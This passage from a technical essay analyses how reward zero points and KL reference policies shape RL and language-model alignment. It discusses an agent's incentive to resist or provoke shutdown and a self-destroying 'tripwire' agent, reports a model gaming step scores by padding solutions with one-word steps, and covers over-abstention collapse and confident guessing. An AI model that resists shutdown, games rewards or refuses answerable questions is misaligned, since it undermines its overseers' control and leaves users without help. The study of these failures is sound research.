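and train the policy to maximise the average value. The weight λ can differ between good and bad labels but is 1 by default. The reference point z₀ is KL(π ‖ π₀), which equals the average log-ratio of the policy's own responses. DPO fits the same scheme, with the rejected response's log-ratio as the reference point.

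An average over the policy's own responses looks like an advantage baseline, but z₀ works differently. Training treats it as a constant when computing each update, and the update moves the policy along ∇ log π(y) with weight

λ · β · σ( β(r − z₀) ) · ( 1 − σ( β(r − z₀) ) ),

upwards for a good response and downwards for a bad one. Since this weight is always positive, moving z₀ never turns encouragement into discouragement. It changes which examples dominate, as the weights for β = 1 show.

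| Log-ratio of the response | Weight at z₀ = 0 | Weight at z₀ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

The weight peaks where the log-ratio equals z₀. At z₀ = 0, a good response that has become less likely than under the reference policy still gets a large weight. At z₀ = 3, its weight is close to zero, and the largest weights go to responses that training has already made about 20 times as likely. Ethayarajh and colleagues think ignoring extreme examples can help because they may be mislabelled, but concede that some of them may be hard and necessary to learn from.

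The effect of z₀ depends on β. At the usual β of 0.1, moving z₀ from 0 to 3 changes the weight of a response with log-ratio 1 by less than 1 per cent. But log-ratios add up over tokens, so if each of 200 tokens becomes 10 per cent more likely, the response's log-ratio is 19. Shifts in z₀ on that scale change the weight noticeably.

### Estimating z₀

Computing the KL divergence properly would require fresh samples from the policy, which are slow to generate. KTO instead pairs each prompt in a small batch with the response to the next prompt, averages the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs, and sets the average to zero if it is negative. Four mismatched pairs with log-ratios of 2, 0.5, −1 and 0.3 would give a z₀ of 0.45 for the whole batch. Ethayarajh and colleagues avoid the matched pairs because people often picked those responses for being unusually good or bad, which makes their log-ratios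 extreme.

The paper acknowledges that the estimate is biased, because the mismatched responses don't come from the current policy and mostly don't answer the prompt. If the policy has learned to avoid a bad response after any prompt, the estimate will be too low. When supervised fine-tuning on the same good responses comes first, the estimate quickly approaches zero, and the paper recommends setting it to zero.

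"KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization" also argues that z₀ stops the policy from bluntly raising the reward of good responses, because the KL divergence would rise too and cancel the gain. This applies to the value of the loss, but the gradient update treats z₀ as a constant and so ignores the policy's effect on it. In Guo and colleagues' experiment with Pythia-6.9B, KTO's average response length grew from 114 to 236 and its win rate fell.

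In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, removing z₀ lowered the grade-school maths score from 53.5 to 49.5 per cent and the score on a set of hard reasoning tasks from 52.6 to 49.0. Scores on general knowledge and coding barely changed. The maths scores are all multiples of half a point, which suggests a test of about 200 problems, so the four-point loss may amount to eight problems. Changing the shape of the value function to log σ lowered the maths and reasoning scores more, by 11.0 and 9.4 points.

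### What preferences don't determine

Ethayarajh and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why KTO can do better than DPO on the same data. In the current version of their paper, the theorem assumes that the value function is logistic and that z₀ stays fixed when a constant that depends only on the prompt is added to the reward. Under these assumptions, every reward function has a counterpart that implies the same preferences and the same optimal policy but different values. The proof adds a constant c > 0 to every reward, which raises every σ(β(r − z₀)). Preferences alone therefore can't determine how satisfied people are with the responses.

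The result depends entirely on the condition on z₀. If z₀ were the average reward, it would also rise by c, and every value would stay the same. KTO defines z₀ as an average of log-ratios, and a constant can't be added to all of them because a policy's probabilities must add up to one. So the theorem shows that values contain information that preferences lack, but not that KTO's z₀ recovers it.

### A reward shift derived from DPO

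Jung, Han and colleagues derive a different zero point in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024). They treat the implied reward r, now including the factor β, as the output of a classifier that separates good responses from bad ones. With a shift δ, the loss is −log σ(r − δ) for a good response and −log σ(δ − r) for a bad one. For a good and a bad response to the same prompt, with rewards r⁺ and r⁻, the two losses always add up to more than the DPO loss. The excess comes from the term

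exp( −(r⁺ − δ) ) + exp( r⁻ − δ ),

which is smallest when δ is the midpoint of the two rewards.

Suppose the good response has a reward of 5 and the bad one a reward of 3, so the DPO loss is 0.13. With δ = 0, the classifier's loss is 3.06, and almost all of the update goes toward lowering the bad response's reward. With δ = 4, the loss is 0.63 and both responses get equal weight, as in DPO. Responses labeled individually have no pair to compute a midpoint from, so Jung and colleagues set δ to the midpoint between the average rewards of all good and all bad responses, smoothed over recent batches.

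This shift and KTO's z₀ appear in the same place in the formula but can have opposite effects. For a good response with log-ratio 1 and β = 1, raising the reference point from 0 to 3 halves the weight in KTO, from 0.20 to 0.10. In the classifier loss, it more than triples the weight, from 0.27 to 0.88, because that loss treats a good response below the reference point as a mistake to correct, however far below it is.

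Good and bad labels may also come from different kinds of prompts. If a model writes well and codes badly, most good labels will be on writing and most bad ones on code. Jung and colleagues therefore reweight the bad examples so that their prompts resemble those of the good ones. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained with the plain classifier won 12.2 per cent of comparisons with GPT-3.5's responses. Adding the shift raised this to 13.8 per cent, reweighting alone to 14.8 per cent, and both together to 16.2 per cent. These results suggest that the mix of prompts matters at least as much as the zero point.

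### The appeal to psychology

KTO takes its name from Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people judge gambles. People evaluate an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point, and in Tversky and Kahneman's experiments a loss typically weighed 2.25 times as much as an equal gain. This supports using some reference point, but not the KL divergence in particular. The gambles were for money, while KTO measures gains in log-probability, which annotators don't perceive. Ethayarajh and colleagues assume that people judge a response against everything the model might have produced. They also say that people's value function for text almost certainly differs from the one for money.

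KTO also departs from the theory in other ways. It replaces the original curve with a logistic one for numerical stability, and its default weights include no loss aversion. For most tasks, the recommended weights favour good examples by up to 1.5 to 1, the opposite of the pattern in the gambling experiments. Ethayarajh and colleagues compare the bias in their estimate of z₀ to people's habit of judging by whatever comes to mind most easily, but this resemblance doesn't make either bias the right standard.

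Later work extends the approach without testing this assumption. *Step-KTO* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives each step of a mathematical solution its own KL reference point. *Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) addresses how people misperceive probabilities, and reports that training on old data with its corrections can match training on fresh samples. Both papers provide evidence on whether the methods work, but neither compares z₀ with a standard that annotators actually use.

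*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) applies KTO to a classifier that answers "good" with probability p, using a reference probability of one half. In this case, r − z₀ reduces to (1 − p) · log( p/(1 − p) ), which is the log-odds used in ordinary logistic regression multiplied by 1 − p, a factor that shrinks as p rises. At p = 0.9, it reduces the log-odds from 2.2 to 0.22.

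## What zero reward means for ending an episode or declining to answer

An agent receives no more reward after its episode ends, so stopping has a score of zero even if no designer chose that value. Designers also need to score a language model's answer of "I don't know", and they often give it zero. Whether zero is better than the alternatives depends on what the system could otherwise get, so raising or lowering the other rewards can change when it stops or declines to answer.

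### Adding a constant to every step

If an episode lasts T steps, adding c to each step's reward changes the return to

(r₁ + c) + … + (r_T + c) = (r₁ + … + r_T) + c · T.

A policy's expected return therefore rises by c times its expected episode length. If every policy has the same expected length, as with the thermostat's fixed day, their ranking stays the same. Otherwise, a positive c favours policies with longer episodes and a negative c favours those with shorter ones.

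Suppose one policy earns a total reward of 1 in 2 steps and another earns 0 in 10. Adding a constant c to the reward at each step changes their totals to 1 + 2c and 10c, so the second policy scores higher whenever c is above 0.125. A designer who adds 0.2 per step, perhaps just to keep the rewards positive, ends up with a policy that takes ten steps and achieves nothing.

The constant c would not affect the ranking of policies if the agent also received it at every step after the episode ended. With a discount factor γ, each step counts γ times as much as the one before, so receiving c at every step forever adds c/(1 − γ) to the value of every policy. The ranking changes only because the designer adds c to the rewards during the episode and leaves the reward afterwards at zero.

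### An idealised agent and its death

The same thing happens with AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent that can learn any computable environment. AIXI considers every computable hypothesis about how the world responds to its actions, gives simpler hypotheses more weight, updates the weights as observations come in, and picks the actions with the highest expected discounted reward. No computer can run it, but researchers use it to prove things about general agents.

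Some of AIXI's hypotheses are programs that stop producing output. The probabilities they assign to the next observation can add up to less than one, for example 0.5 for one observation and 0.3 for another, leaving 0.2 unassigned. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret the missing 0.2 as the probability that the agent dies, meaning that it receives no more observations and takes no more actions. They prove that the agent assigns death the same value as entering a state where the reward is 0 forever.

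They then consider a version of the agent that already knows its true environment. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, this agent never takes an action that leads to certain death, as long as some other action has a positive value. If all rewards are negative, it takes a fatal action whenever one is available. Subtracting 1 from every reward changes the reward for staying alive from, say, 0.4 per step to −0.6, while death stays at 0. Giving death an explicit reward that shifts by the same amount as the others would remove this effect.

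AIXI has to learn how dangerous its environment is, but it can't learn from its own death, so each risky step it survives counts as evidence that the environment is safe. Martin and colleagues prove that its estimated risk of death on the course of action it follows tends to zero, whatever the true risk. It may still believe that untried actions are fatal. For example, an agent that has never jumped off a cliff has no evidence that it would survive the fall, so the value assigned to death can still influence whether it jumps.

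### Missing probability as ignorance

In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to coincide with a chance of death. They propose that it could equally represent ignorance, where a hypothesis makes no prediction about what comes next. The agent then considers every way of assigning the missing probability and assumes the worst one.

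One of their examples has a safe action that pays 1 and a risky action that pays 2 but has a 1/2 chance of ending the interaction before it pays. The reward at step t counts 2⁻ᵗ. Always playing safe is worth 1. If the end means death, always taking the risk is worth

Σ 2 · 2⁻ᵗ · 2⁻ᵗ = 2/3,

so the agent plays safe. If the end means ignorance, the worst continuation still pays 1 per step, because 1 is the lowest reward in this environment. This adds Σ (1 − 2⁻ᵗ) · 2⁻ᵗ = 2/3, for a total of 4/3. Wyeth and Hutter note only that the value rises, but the sum shows that it rises far enough to reverse the agent's choice.

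Under this reading, adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change how the agent ranks policies. The worst possible reward shifts with the others, so the value of every policy changes by the same amount. An agent with rewards between −1 and 0 treats a gap as an unending reward of −1 and avoids it, just as an agent with rewards between 0 and 1 avoids an unending reward of 0.

However, the result now depends on which rewards count as possible. If 0 were one of them, the risky policy would be worth 2/3 again, even if the environment never gave a reward of 0. Wyeth and Hutter also acknowledge that ignorance doesn't by itself justify assuming the worst.

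### Being switched off

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) discusses the shutdown problem, which is that a capable agent may resist being switched off because it can't pursue its goal afterwards. The agent's incentive depends on how the reward for shutdown compares with the reward it expects from continuing to run. If it expects 10 more from running and shutdown is worth 0, it gains from disabling the switch whenever doing so loses it less than 10. If shutdown is worth 15, it gains from getting itself switched off. It is indifferent only when shutdown is worth exactly 10, and that number changes with the reward it expects from running, so no fixed shutdown reward keeps it indifferent for long.

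A designer could instead give the agent a reward at shutdown equal to what it would have expected to receive by continuing. This removes the agent's incentive to resist or provoke a shutdown. It also leaves the agent with no incentive to keep the switch working, since a broken switch doesn't reduce its expected reward.

Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using the zero point as a "tripwire". An agent whose rewards are all negative would try to end its own existence once it was competent enough to find a way, ideally before it could make itself much more intelligent. The tripwire needs no explicit rule that the agent could get around. They concede that a suicidal agent is itself dangerous, and that designers would have to give it a relatively safe way to destroy itself.

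Wyeth and Hutter's analysis suggests another objection, that the tripwire works only if the agent values its own end at 0. An agent that assumes the worst continuation when a prediction is missing would avoid its end however negative its ordinary rewards were. The tripwire would therefore depend on how the agent interprets a missing prediction.

### Imitating an expert

Real training systems have the same fault. In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), an agent learns from expert demonstrations without seeing the true reward. A second network, the discriminator, estimates the probability D that an action in a given state came from the expert rather than the agent. The agent's reward increases with D. Two common reward functions are −log(1 − D), which is never negative, and log D, which is never positive. Both implicitly give zero reward after the episode ends.

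*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the problem with three states. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. The agent goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2, and then to the goal. For these two paths, the best possible discriminator gives D = 1/2 for the move from 1 to 2, D = 2/3 for the move to the goal, and D = 0 for the step back. With the positive reward, those moves earn 0.69, 1.10 and 0. At a discount factor of 0.99, the expert's path has a return of 1.78 and the detour has a return of 2.44, so the agent earns more by looping than by imitating the expert.

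The sign of the reward can matter so much that the agent hardly needs the demonstrations. Kostrikov and colleagues fixed D at 0.5, which gives a constant reward of 0.69 per step, and trained an agent on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it gets into a bad pose. The agent reached about a third of the expert's score and did better than one trained to copy the expert's actions directly. A positive reward suits Hopper because staying upright is most of the task.

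A positive reward with an implicit zero doesn't suit tasks that the agent should finish quickly. Kostrikov and colleagues used virtual reality to record 600 human demonstrations for a simulated robot arm, which had to reach for a block or push one block next to another. The agent failed completely with this combination.

Their remedy is to add an extra state that follows the end of every episode and lasts forever. The discriminator learns a reward for this state by comparing how often the expert and the agent reach it. With this change, the arm quickly learned to imitate the demonstrations. At a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 0.1 per step in the extra state is worth 9.9 at the end of the episode, so even a small learned reward can strongly encourage or discourage ending it.

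### Several ways for an episode to end

A single learned reward for ending an episode is the same whether the agent succeeds or fails. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (Jena, Agrawal and Sycara, 2020) tested this kind of reward on five small grid worlds. It also tested a "neutral" reward, log D − log(1 − D), which is positive when D is above one half and negative below it. The table gives the percentage of 60 test episodes in which the agent completed the task.

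| Task | What ends the episode | Positive reward | Negative reward | Learned reward for ending | Neutral reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to a goal | The goal | 3 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Fetch a key, unlock a door, reach a goal | The goal | 0 | 100 | 83 | 100 |
| Open the red door out of four | Any door | 0 | 93 | 26 | 97 |
| Open the red door, then the blue one | The blue door | 0 | 83 | 70 | 91 |
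| Cross a room with lava | The goal or the lava | 0 | 85 | 76 | 97 |

With the positive reward, episodes ran until the time limit, an effect Jena and colleagues call survival bias. The negative reward produced termination bias, which helps when only success can end the episode. With a constant negative reward and no demonstrations, the agent always reached the goal in the first task. In the third task, the same reward led it to the red door in 38 per cent of episodes, compared with the 25 per cent expected from picking a door at random.

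The learned reward for ending did worst where the agent could open the wrong door, because opening the right door and opening the wrong one both lead to the same extra state. But Jena and colleagues had rewritten the method to learn on-policy, so these results may understate how well the original works.

They also prove that the neutral reward prevents both biases, assuming a discriminator that always rewards expert actions and penalises all others by the same amount. But Kostrikov and colleagues point out that early in training, a real discriminator can easily tell the agent from the expert, so most neutral rewards are negative and the agent learns to end episodes early. This does less harm in the five grid worlds, where the agent has a task to finish, than it would on Hopper. For tasks where the goal is to stay alive, the learned reward for ending the episode is better supported.

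### Scoring a solution step by step

In language models, the survival bonus is a reward for padding. A process reward model scores each step of a written solution by how likely the step is to be correct, usually between 0 and 1. If training adds up these scores, every extra step increases the total reward.

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct with PPO on mathematics problems and added such step scores to a reward for the right final answer. The model learned to write long strings of tiny steps, some just a single word or an emoji. In one solution, a step containing only the word "nothing" scored 0.13, and the total came to 146. A right answer was worth 5, so about 40 such steps earned more reward than solving the problem.

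On the MATH benchmark, the model solved 24.9 per cent of problems before training and 30.6 per cent after training on final answers alone. With the step scores added, it solved 11.2 per cent after one pass through the data. Normalising the step scores only delayed the drop. Accuracy was 29.7 per cent after two passes and 12.4 per cent after five.

Gao and colleagues propose two repairs. "Clip" subtracts a threshold from each step's score and replaces any positive result with 0, so an extra step can cost something but never pay. "Delta" rewards each step with its own score minus the next step's, and leaves out the score of the last step. For a solution of four steps, the total is

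(r₁ − r₂) + (r₂ − r₃) + r₃ = r₁.

The sum equals the first step's score no matter how many steps the model adds. So adding a constant to all the scores raises every solution's total by the same amount, and the constant cancels.

When scored on the model's most likely answer, Clip alone reached 30.3 per cent, Delta alone 30.7, and the two together 31.4. When the model sampled answers at random, each repair beat training on final answers alone by about one point. The repairs therefore mostly undo the harm, and the step scores add little to a reward that already checks the final answer.

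A model can exploit a reward that depends on the number of steps by padding its reasoning or by taking very few steps. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, reports that some studies found many correct but needless steps and others found extremely few, with no improvement in accuracy in either case.

### The score for "I don't know"

Declining to answer is a choice within a single response, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. What matters is where "I don't know" stands between a right answer and a wrong one. Let a right answer earn 1, a wrong answer −k and an abstention a. A model that is right with probability p expects p − k(1 − p) from answering, so answering pays when

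p > (a + k)/(1 + k).

If abstaining earns 0, a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns −k, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above k/(1 + k). This threshold is 50 per cent for k = 1 and 90 per cent for k = 9. If wrong answers also earn 0, the threshold is 0, and any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected reward than abstaining.

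Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this last rule helps explain why language models state falsehoods with confidence. They asked a model three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. Under right-or-wrong grading, a random date scores 1/365 on average and "I don't know" scores 0, so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits its uncertainty. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

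They propose that benchmarks state a confidence threshold t in the question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. (They give a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75 per cent, but the formula gives 3.) They concede that the choice of t may be somewhat arbitrary. Stating t at least gives the model the standard that applies. If the penalty is unstated, no single model can do best under every standard.

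### Training with three rewards

The same scores can serve as training rewards. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) suggests setting k according to the field of use, with 1 for homework help and 100 for medical diagnosis, where the model should answer only if it is 99 per cent sure.

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used k = 1 with GRPO to train Llama 3.1 8B on factual questions, with retrieved documents to consult. Before training, the model answered 43.5 per cent of questions wrongly. Scoring abstentions the same as wrong answers reduced this to 39.5 per cent and almost eliminated abstention. Giving abstentions a separate score of 0 reduced it to 19.4 per cent. The share of right answers was 56.6 per cent with the separate score and 60.3 per cent without it, so most of the additional abstentions were on questions that the model would otherwise have got wrong.

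Wei and colleagues then varied the reward for abstaining and concluded that 0 is best. They measured success as the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which also gives abstentions 0. The last three columns of the table show the same models' scores with different values for an abstention.

| Abstention reward in training | Threshold for answering (%) | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Abstained (%) | Score if an abstention counts −0.5 | Score if it counts 0 | Score if it counts 0.5 |
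|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25 | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 | 23.1 | 30.8 | 38.5 |
| 0 | 50 | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 | 25.2 | 37.2 | 49.2 |
| 0.5 | 75 | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 | 17.9 | 34.7 | 51.6 |

If an abstention is worth half a right answer, the model that received 0.5 for abstaining ranks first. The experiment shows that the reward changes behaviour in the expected direction, and *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same result across several models and datasets. The experiment can't show that 0 is the right reward for abstaining, because that depends on how much worse a wrong answer is for the user than no answer.

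*TIAR* (2026) objects that rewards of 1, 0 and −1 fix the threshold for answering at 50 per cent for every question, and proposes an abstention reward that varies with difficulty. It bases this reward on the loss the model avoids by abstaining minus the gain it gives up, which is (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p, where p is the probability of answering correctly. Answering is worth 2p − 1, so if the abstention reward equals 1 − 2p, the two options still break even at p = 0.5. The new reward would then double the difference in value between answering and abstaining without moving the threshold.

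An even more generous rule scores "I don't know" the same as a right answer. By the formula, a model should then answer only if it is certain. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) trained Qwen3-8B this way, and the model abstained on 55.2 per cent of the factual questions in PopQA and 27.5 per cent of the multiple-choice science questions in GPQA. A KL penalty in training kept it from abstaining on everything. In the exact KL-regularised solution, two responses with equal rewards keep the relative odds they had under the reference policy, so if the reference policy answered a question correctly and rarely abstained, the trained model does the same.

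### When refusing takes over

Training can fail to produce a model that follows a well-chosen threshold. *KARL* (2026) reports that fixed rewards of 1, 0 and −1 can make a model abstain more and more until every response in a group is an abstention. All the advantages are then zero and learning stops.

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor*, explain how this can happen even on questions that the model could answer. In their analysis, the model answers with probability σ(v), where v is a number that training adjusts. On average, the update changes v in proportion to

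σ(v) · (1 − σ(v)) · [ (1 + k)p − k − β(v − v₀) ],

where v₀ is the value under the reference policy. The first two terms in the square brackets are the expected reward for answering, and the last is the pull of the KL penalty. The factor in front multiplies both, and it approaches zero as the model stops answering. The KL penalty therefore loses its force just when the model has moved furthest from the reference policy.

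If every question had its own v, this would do little harm, because v would rise for questions worth answering. But in a language model, questions share parameters. Suppose half the questions have p = 0.9, the other half have p = 0.2, and k = 4.5. Answering earns an expected reward of 0.45 on the first half and −3.4 on the second, for an average of −1.475, so a shared v falls for both. As it falls, the average reward rises from −1.475 towards 0, which looks like progress on the training curve.

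Che and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B with a mixture of questions on which answering everything lost points on average. On 500 held-out questions that the model could answer well, the median probability of answering fell from practically 1 to at most 0.008 within ten updates in all three runs. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94 to 97 per cent of the time. In a control experiment that excluded the difficult questions from the reward update, the median stayed at 1. A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten updates, stayed collapsed for about 6,000, and then recovered on most of the questions.

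When answers are rare, dividing by the group's standard deviation, as the original GRPO does, also removes the effect of the penalty's size. A group of G responses then typically contains at most one answer. If that answer earns r and all the abstentions earn 0, its advantage after the division is √(G − 1) when r is positive and −√(G − 1) when r is negative, so training behaves as if k were 1. With k = 9, the designer wants answers only above 90 per cent confidence, but training encourages them above 50 per cent.

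Wei and colleagues' results suggest that total collapse is not inevitable. Without retrieved documents, Qwen2.5-7B initially answered 48.1 per cent of the questions on their main benchmark wrongly and 30.6 per cent correctly, so answering lost points on average. After training with k = 1, it abstained on about two thirds of the questions and still answered 24.9 per cent correctly. Che and colleagues forced their models to choose between answering and refusing at the first word, and have not tested refusals in free text. The mixture of questions and the higher penalties they consider may also make collapse more likely.

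They fix this by removing abstention from training. The model answers every question and reports a confidence c between 0 and 1. It earns 2 points for a right answer, plus 1 − (Y − c)², where Y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second term averages highest when c equals the true probability of being right. On its own, it would reward failure on hard questions, because a model that is right 40 per cent of the time and reports c = 0.4 averages 0.76, while one that is always wrong and reports c = 0 gets 1. The 2 points for a right answer outweigh that incentive.

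With this reward, the share of questions on which the 1.5-billion-parameter model was confident enough to answer rose from 47 to about 80 per cent, and accuracy rose from 43 to 69 per cent. In these experiments, a small added component computed the confidence from the model's internal state, so it is unclear whether confidence stated in words would work as well. The system does not abstain during training. In use, it abstains when c is below k/(1 + k), so a developer can change k without retraining the model.

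## The reference policy in KL-regularised training

The exact solution to KL-regularised training shows how the reward trades off against the reference policy. Dividing the formula for one response y by the formula for another response y′ cancels Z, and taking logarithms gives

log( π₁(y) / π₁(y′) ) = log( π₀(y) / π₀(y′) ) + ( r(y) − r(y′) ) / β.

The final log-odds between two responses are their log-odds under the reference policy plus the difference in reward divided by β.

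### The price of a rare response

Suppose the reference policy gives one response a probability of 0.5 and another a probability of one in a million. The log of their ratio is about 13.1, so the rare response needs a reward 13.1β higher to become equally likely under the optimal policy. If the rewards come from a Bradley–Terry reward model and β is 1, people would have to prefer the rare response 500,000 times out of 500,001. At β = 0.1, they would have to prefer it only 79 per cent of the time.

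Large gaps in reference probability are normal between long texts, because small differences compound over the tokens. If one response is 10 per cent less likely than another at each of 200 tokens, its reward must be about 21β higher for the two to be equally likely under the optimal policy.

A bounded reward can't always outweigh the KL penalty. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) points out that the ratio between the optimal policy and the reference policy is bounded, and that both give nonzero probability to exactly the same responses, so a response with zero reference probability stays at zero. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no response can become more than exp(1/β) times as likely as under the reference policy, which is about 22,000 times at β = 0.1. At that β, if the only right answer has a reference probability of one in a million, the optimal policy gives it about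 2 per cent of the time.

### Reasons for anchoring to the supervised model

The reference policy is usually the model after supervised fine-tuning on examples of good responses. The reasons for anchoring to this model don't all support the same choice of reference.

One reason to keep the policy close to a reference is to keep the text fluent and varied. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the policy with the highest expected reward puts all its probability on the top-scoring response, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. Maximising reward alone has made models repetitive and less fluent in tasks from translation to dialogue. This reason would justify using any fluent and varied model as the reference, including one that has had no supervised fine-tuning.

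Another reason for the KL penalty, given by Rafailov and colleagues, is to keep the policy where the reward model is accurate. That would justify anchoring to the policy whose responses the annotators compared. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) liken a reward model to the Elo ratings of chess players, because a response's score depends on which other responses it was compared with in training. With enough data, this dependence would disappear if the Bradley–Terry model fitted people's preferences exactly. To stay where the reward model is accurate, a developer who trains it on someone else's comparison data should anchor to the model that wrote the responses.

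Korbak and colleagues prefer a Bayesian reading, in which the reference policy is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence from the reward, and the optimal policy is the posterior. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) uses the same equivalence for agents that act over many steps. The reference policy should then represent what the developer believes about good responses before seeing the reward. A supervised model does this only roughly, since it can give a response low probability either because the response is bad or because few people would think of it.

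The Bayesian reading also separates the target from the method of reaching it. To stop a model from swearing, for example, a developer could define the target as the reference policy with all swearing removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up. The developer could reach this target without any training by generating responses from the reference policy and discarding those with swear words, so the result would still depend on the reference policy. Korbak and colleagues concede that their account gives little guidance on choosing settings such as β.

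In practice, the policy also starts training as a copy of the reference, which anchors it even without a penalty. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that an explicit KL penalty often has much the same effect as stopping training at a chosen KL divergence. It cites a finding that the penalty led to higher measured reward at the same divergence, but not higher true reward.

### Preferences that the reference policy overrides

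Anchoring also passes on the starting model's biases. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, show that this happens even with a perfect reward model. They want a model's answers to match the distribution of human preferences. By this standard, if 70 per cent of people prefer coffee to tea, the model should recommend coffee 70 per cent of the time. The table applies the log-odds form to this case.

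| Coffee's share under the reference policy (%) | Final share at β = 1 (%) | Final share at β = 0.1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 70 | over 99.9 |
| 10 | 21 | 99.8 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 98 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 32 |

At β = 1, the final policy matches people's preferences only if the reference policy gives the two answers equal probability. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case preference collapse and emphasise that it can wipe out minority preferences. But the formula underweights whichever answer the reference policy rarely gives, which in the lower rows of the table is the majority's favourite. Lowering β weakens the reference policy's influence but exaggerates the reward, which also distorts the result.

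Xiao and colleagues also prove that replacing the KL divergence with another f-divergence doesn't remove the bias, because the reference probability still multiplies each response's weight.

They sampled pairs of responses from two language models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, to see how common the extreme case is. The reference policy usually gave one response nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were more even. They suspect differences in length are partly responsible, since the probability of a longer response is the product of more token probabilities.

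I think a text's low probability is weak evidence that the opinion it expresses has disappeared. An opinion's share is the total probability of all the texts that express it. Thousands of different texts can recommend tea, so each can be very improbable even if the model recommends tea half the time.

The proposed remedy is to reward entropy instead of penalising KL divergence from a reference policy. With β = 1, the optimal policy is the softmax of the rewards, as it would be with a uniform reference policy. Applying this directly ruined OPT-1.3B's language. Its perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to the model, was about 2,344, compared with about 7 under ordinary KL-regularised training. Most strings of tokens are nonsense, and a uniform reference gives each of them as much initial weight as a proper sentence.

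Xiao and colleagues use the reference policy to decide which responses count as natural text, and reward entropy only among those. On Llama-2-7B with β = 1, the average divergence between the model's preferences and the reward model's fell from 2.23 to 1.57. The average response also grew from 108 to 254 tokens, and entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79, even though the method is supposed to encourage variety.

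Matching annotators' preferences is also a debatable goal. It suits questions of taste, but if 30 per cent of annotators prefer a wrong answer to a factual question, a model that matches them will give that answer 30 per cent of the time.

### Aligning before or after distillation

Developers often make a small model by distillation, which means training it on a larger model's outputs. Distillation tends to preserve common behaviours and lose rare ones. Cha and Cho (2025) argue in *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* that a distilled model is therefore a poor reference policy, and that developers should align the larger model before distilling it.

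A lost behaviour is hard to recover for two reasons: the policy rarely samples it, so it can rarely earn a reward, and the KL penalty discourages the policy from making it more likely. The claim that DPO's gradient vanishes if the reference policy almost never gives the preferred response is false at the start of training, when the policy equals the reference and every pair has the same loss. The gradient fades as the policy moves away from the reference, so it may become very small for a badly misranked pair before the policy ranks the two responses correctly.

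Cha and Cho first tested the idea on points in a plane. The true distribution had eight clusters, the larger model had six and the distilled model had three or four. The reward peaked at the centre of one chosen cluster. Before alignment, the larger model produced more than twice as many samples near the maximum reward as the three-cluster model. Over 20 random seeds and a range of settings, aligning before distilling gave higher rewards in nearly every case under PPO, GRPO and DPO. Training the distilled model for longer did not close the gap.

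The second test used SmolLM2, a family of small open language models. A 360-million-parameter model learned from the outputs of a 1.7-billion-parameter one, and a 135-million-parameter model was distilled from the 360-million-parameter one. The final model had 135 million parameters whether alignment or distillation came first. With β at 0.7 and three seeds, aligning first gave higher rewards under both PPO and DPO. It also covered more of the original distribution under PPO, but slightly less under DPO.

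However, the language-model test provides little evidence about rare behaviours. Its reward came from another model, distilled from the 360-million-parameter one at a low temperature, which concentrates probability on the most common text. The target was therefore common text, and it came from the 360-million-parameter model, which was the reference in the align-first runs and was larger than the other reference. A cleaner test would train the same small policy against different reference policies. Cha and Cho note that their models were small, their reward had no noise and every text began with the prompt "The".

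### Several reference policies at once

A developer can penalise divergence from several reference policies instead of choosing one. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) gives the exact solution when the penalty is a weighted average of the KL divergences from each reference. The solution has the usual form, with π₀ replaced by the weighted geometric mean of the references, rescaled so that its probabilities add up to one.

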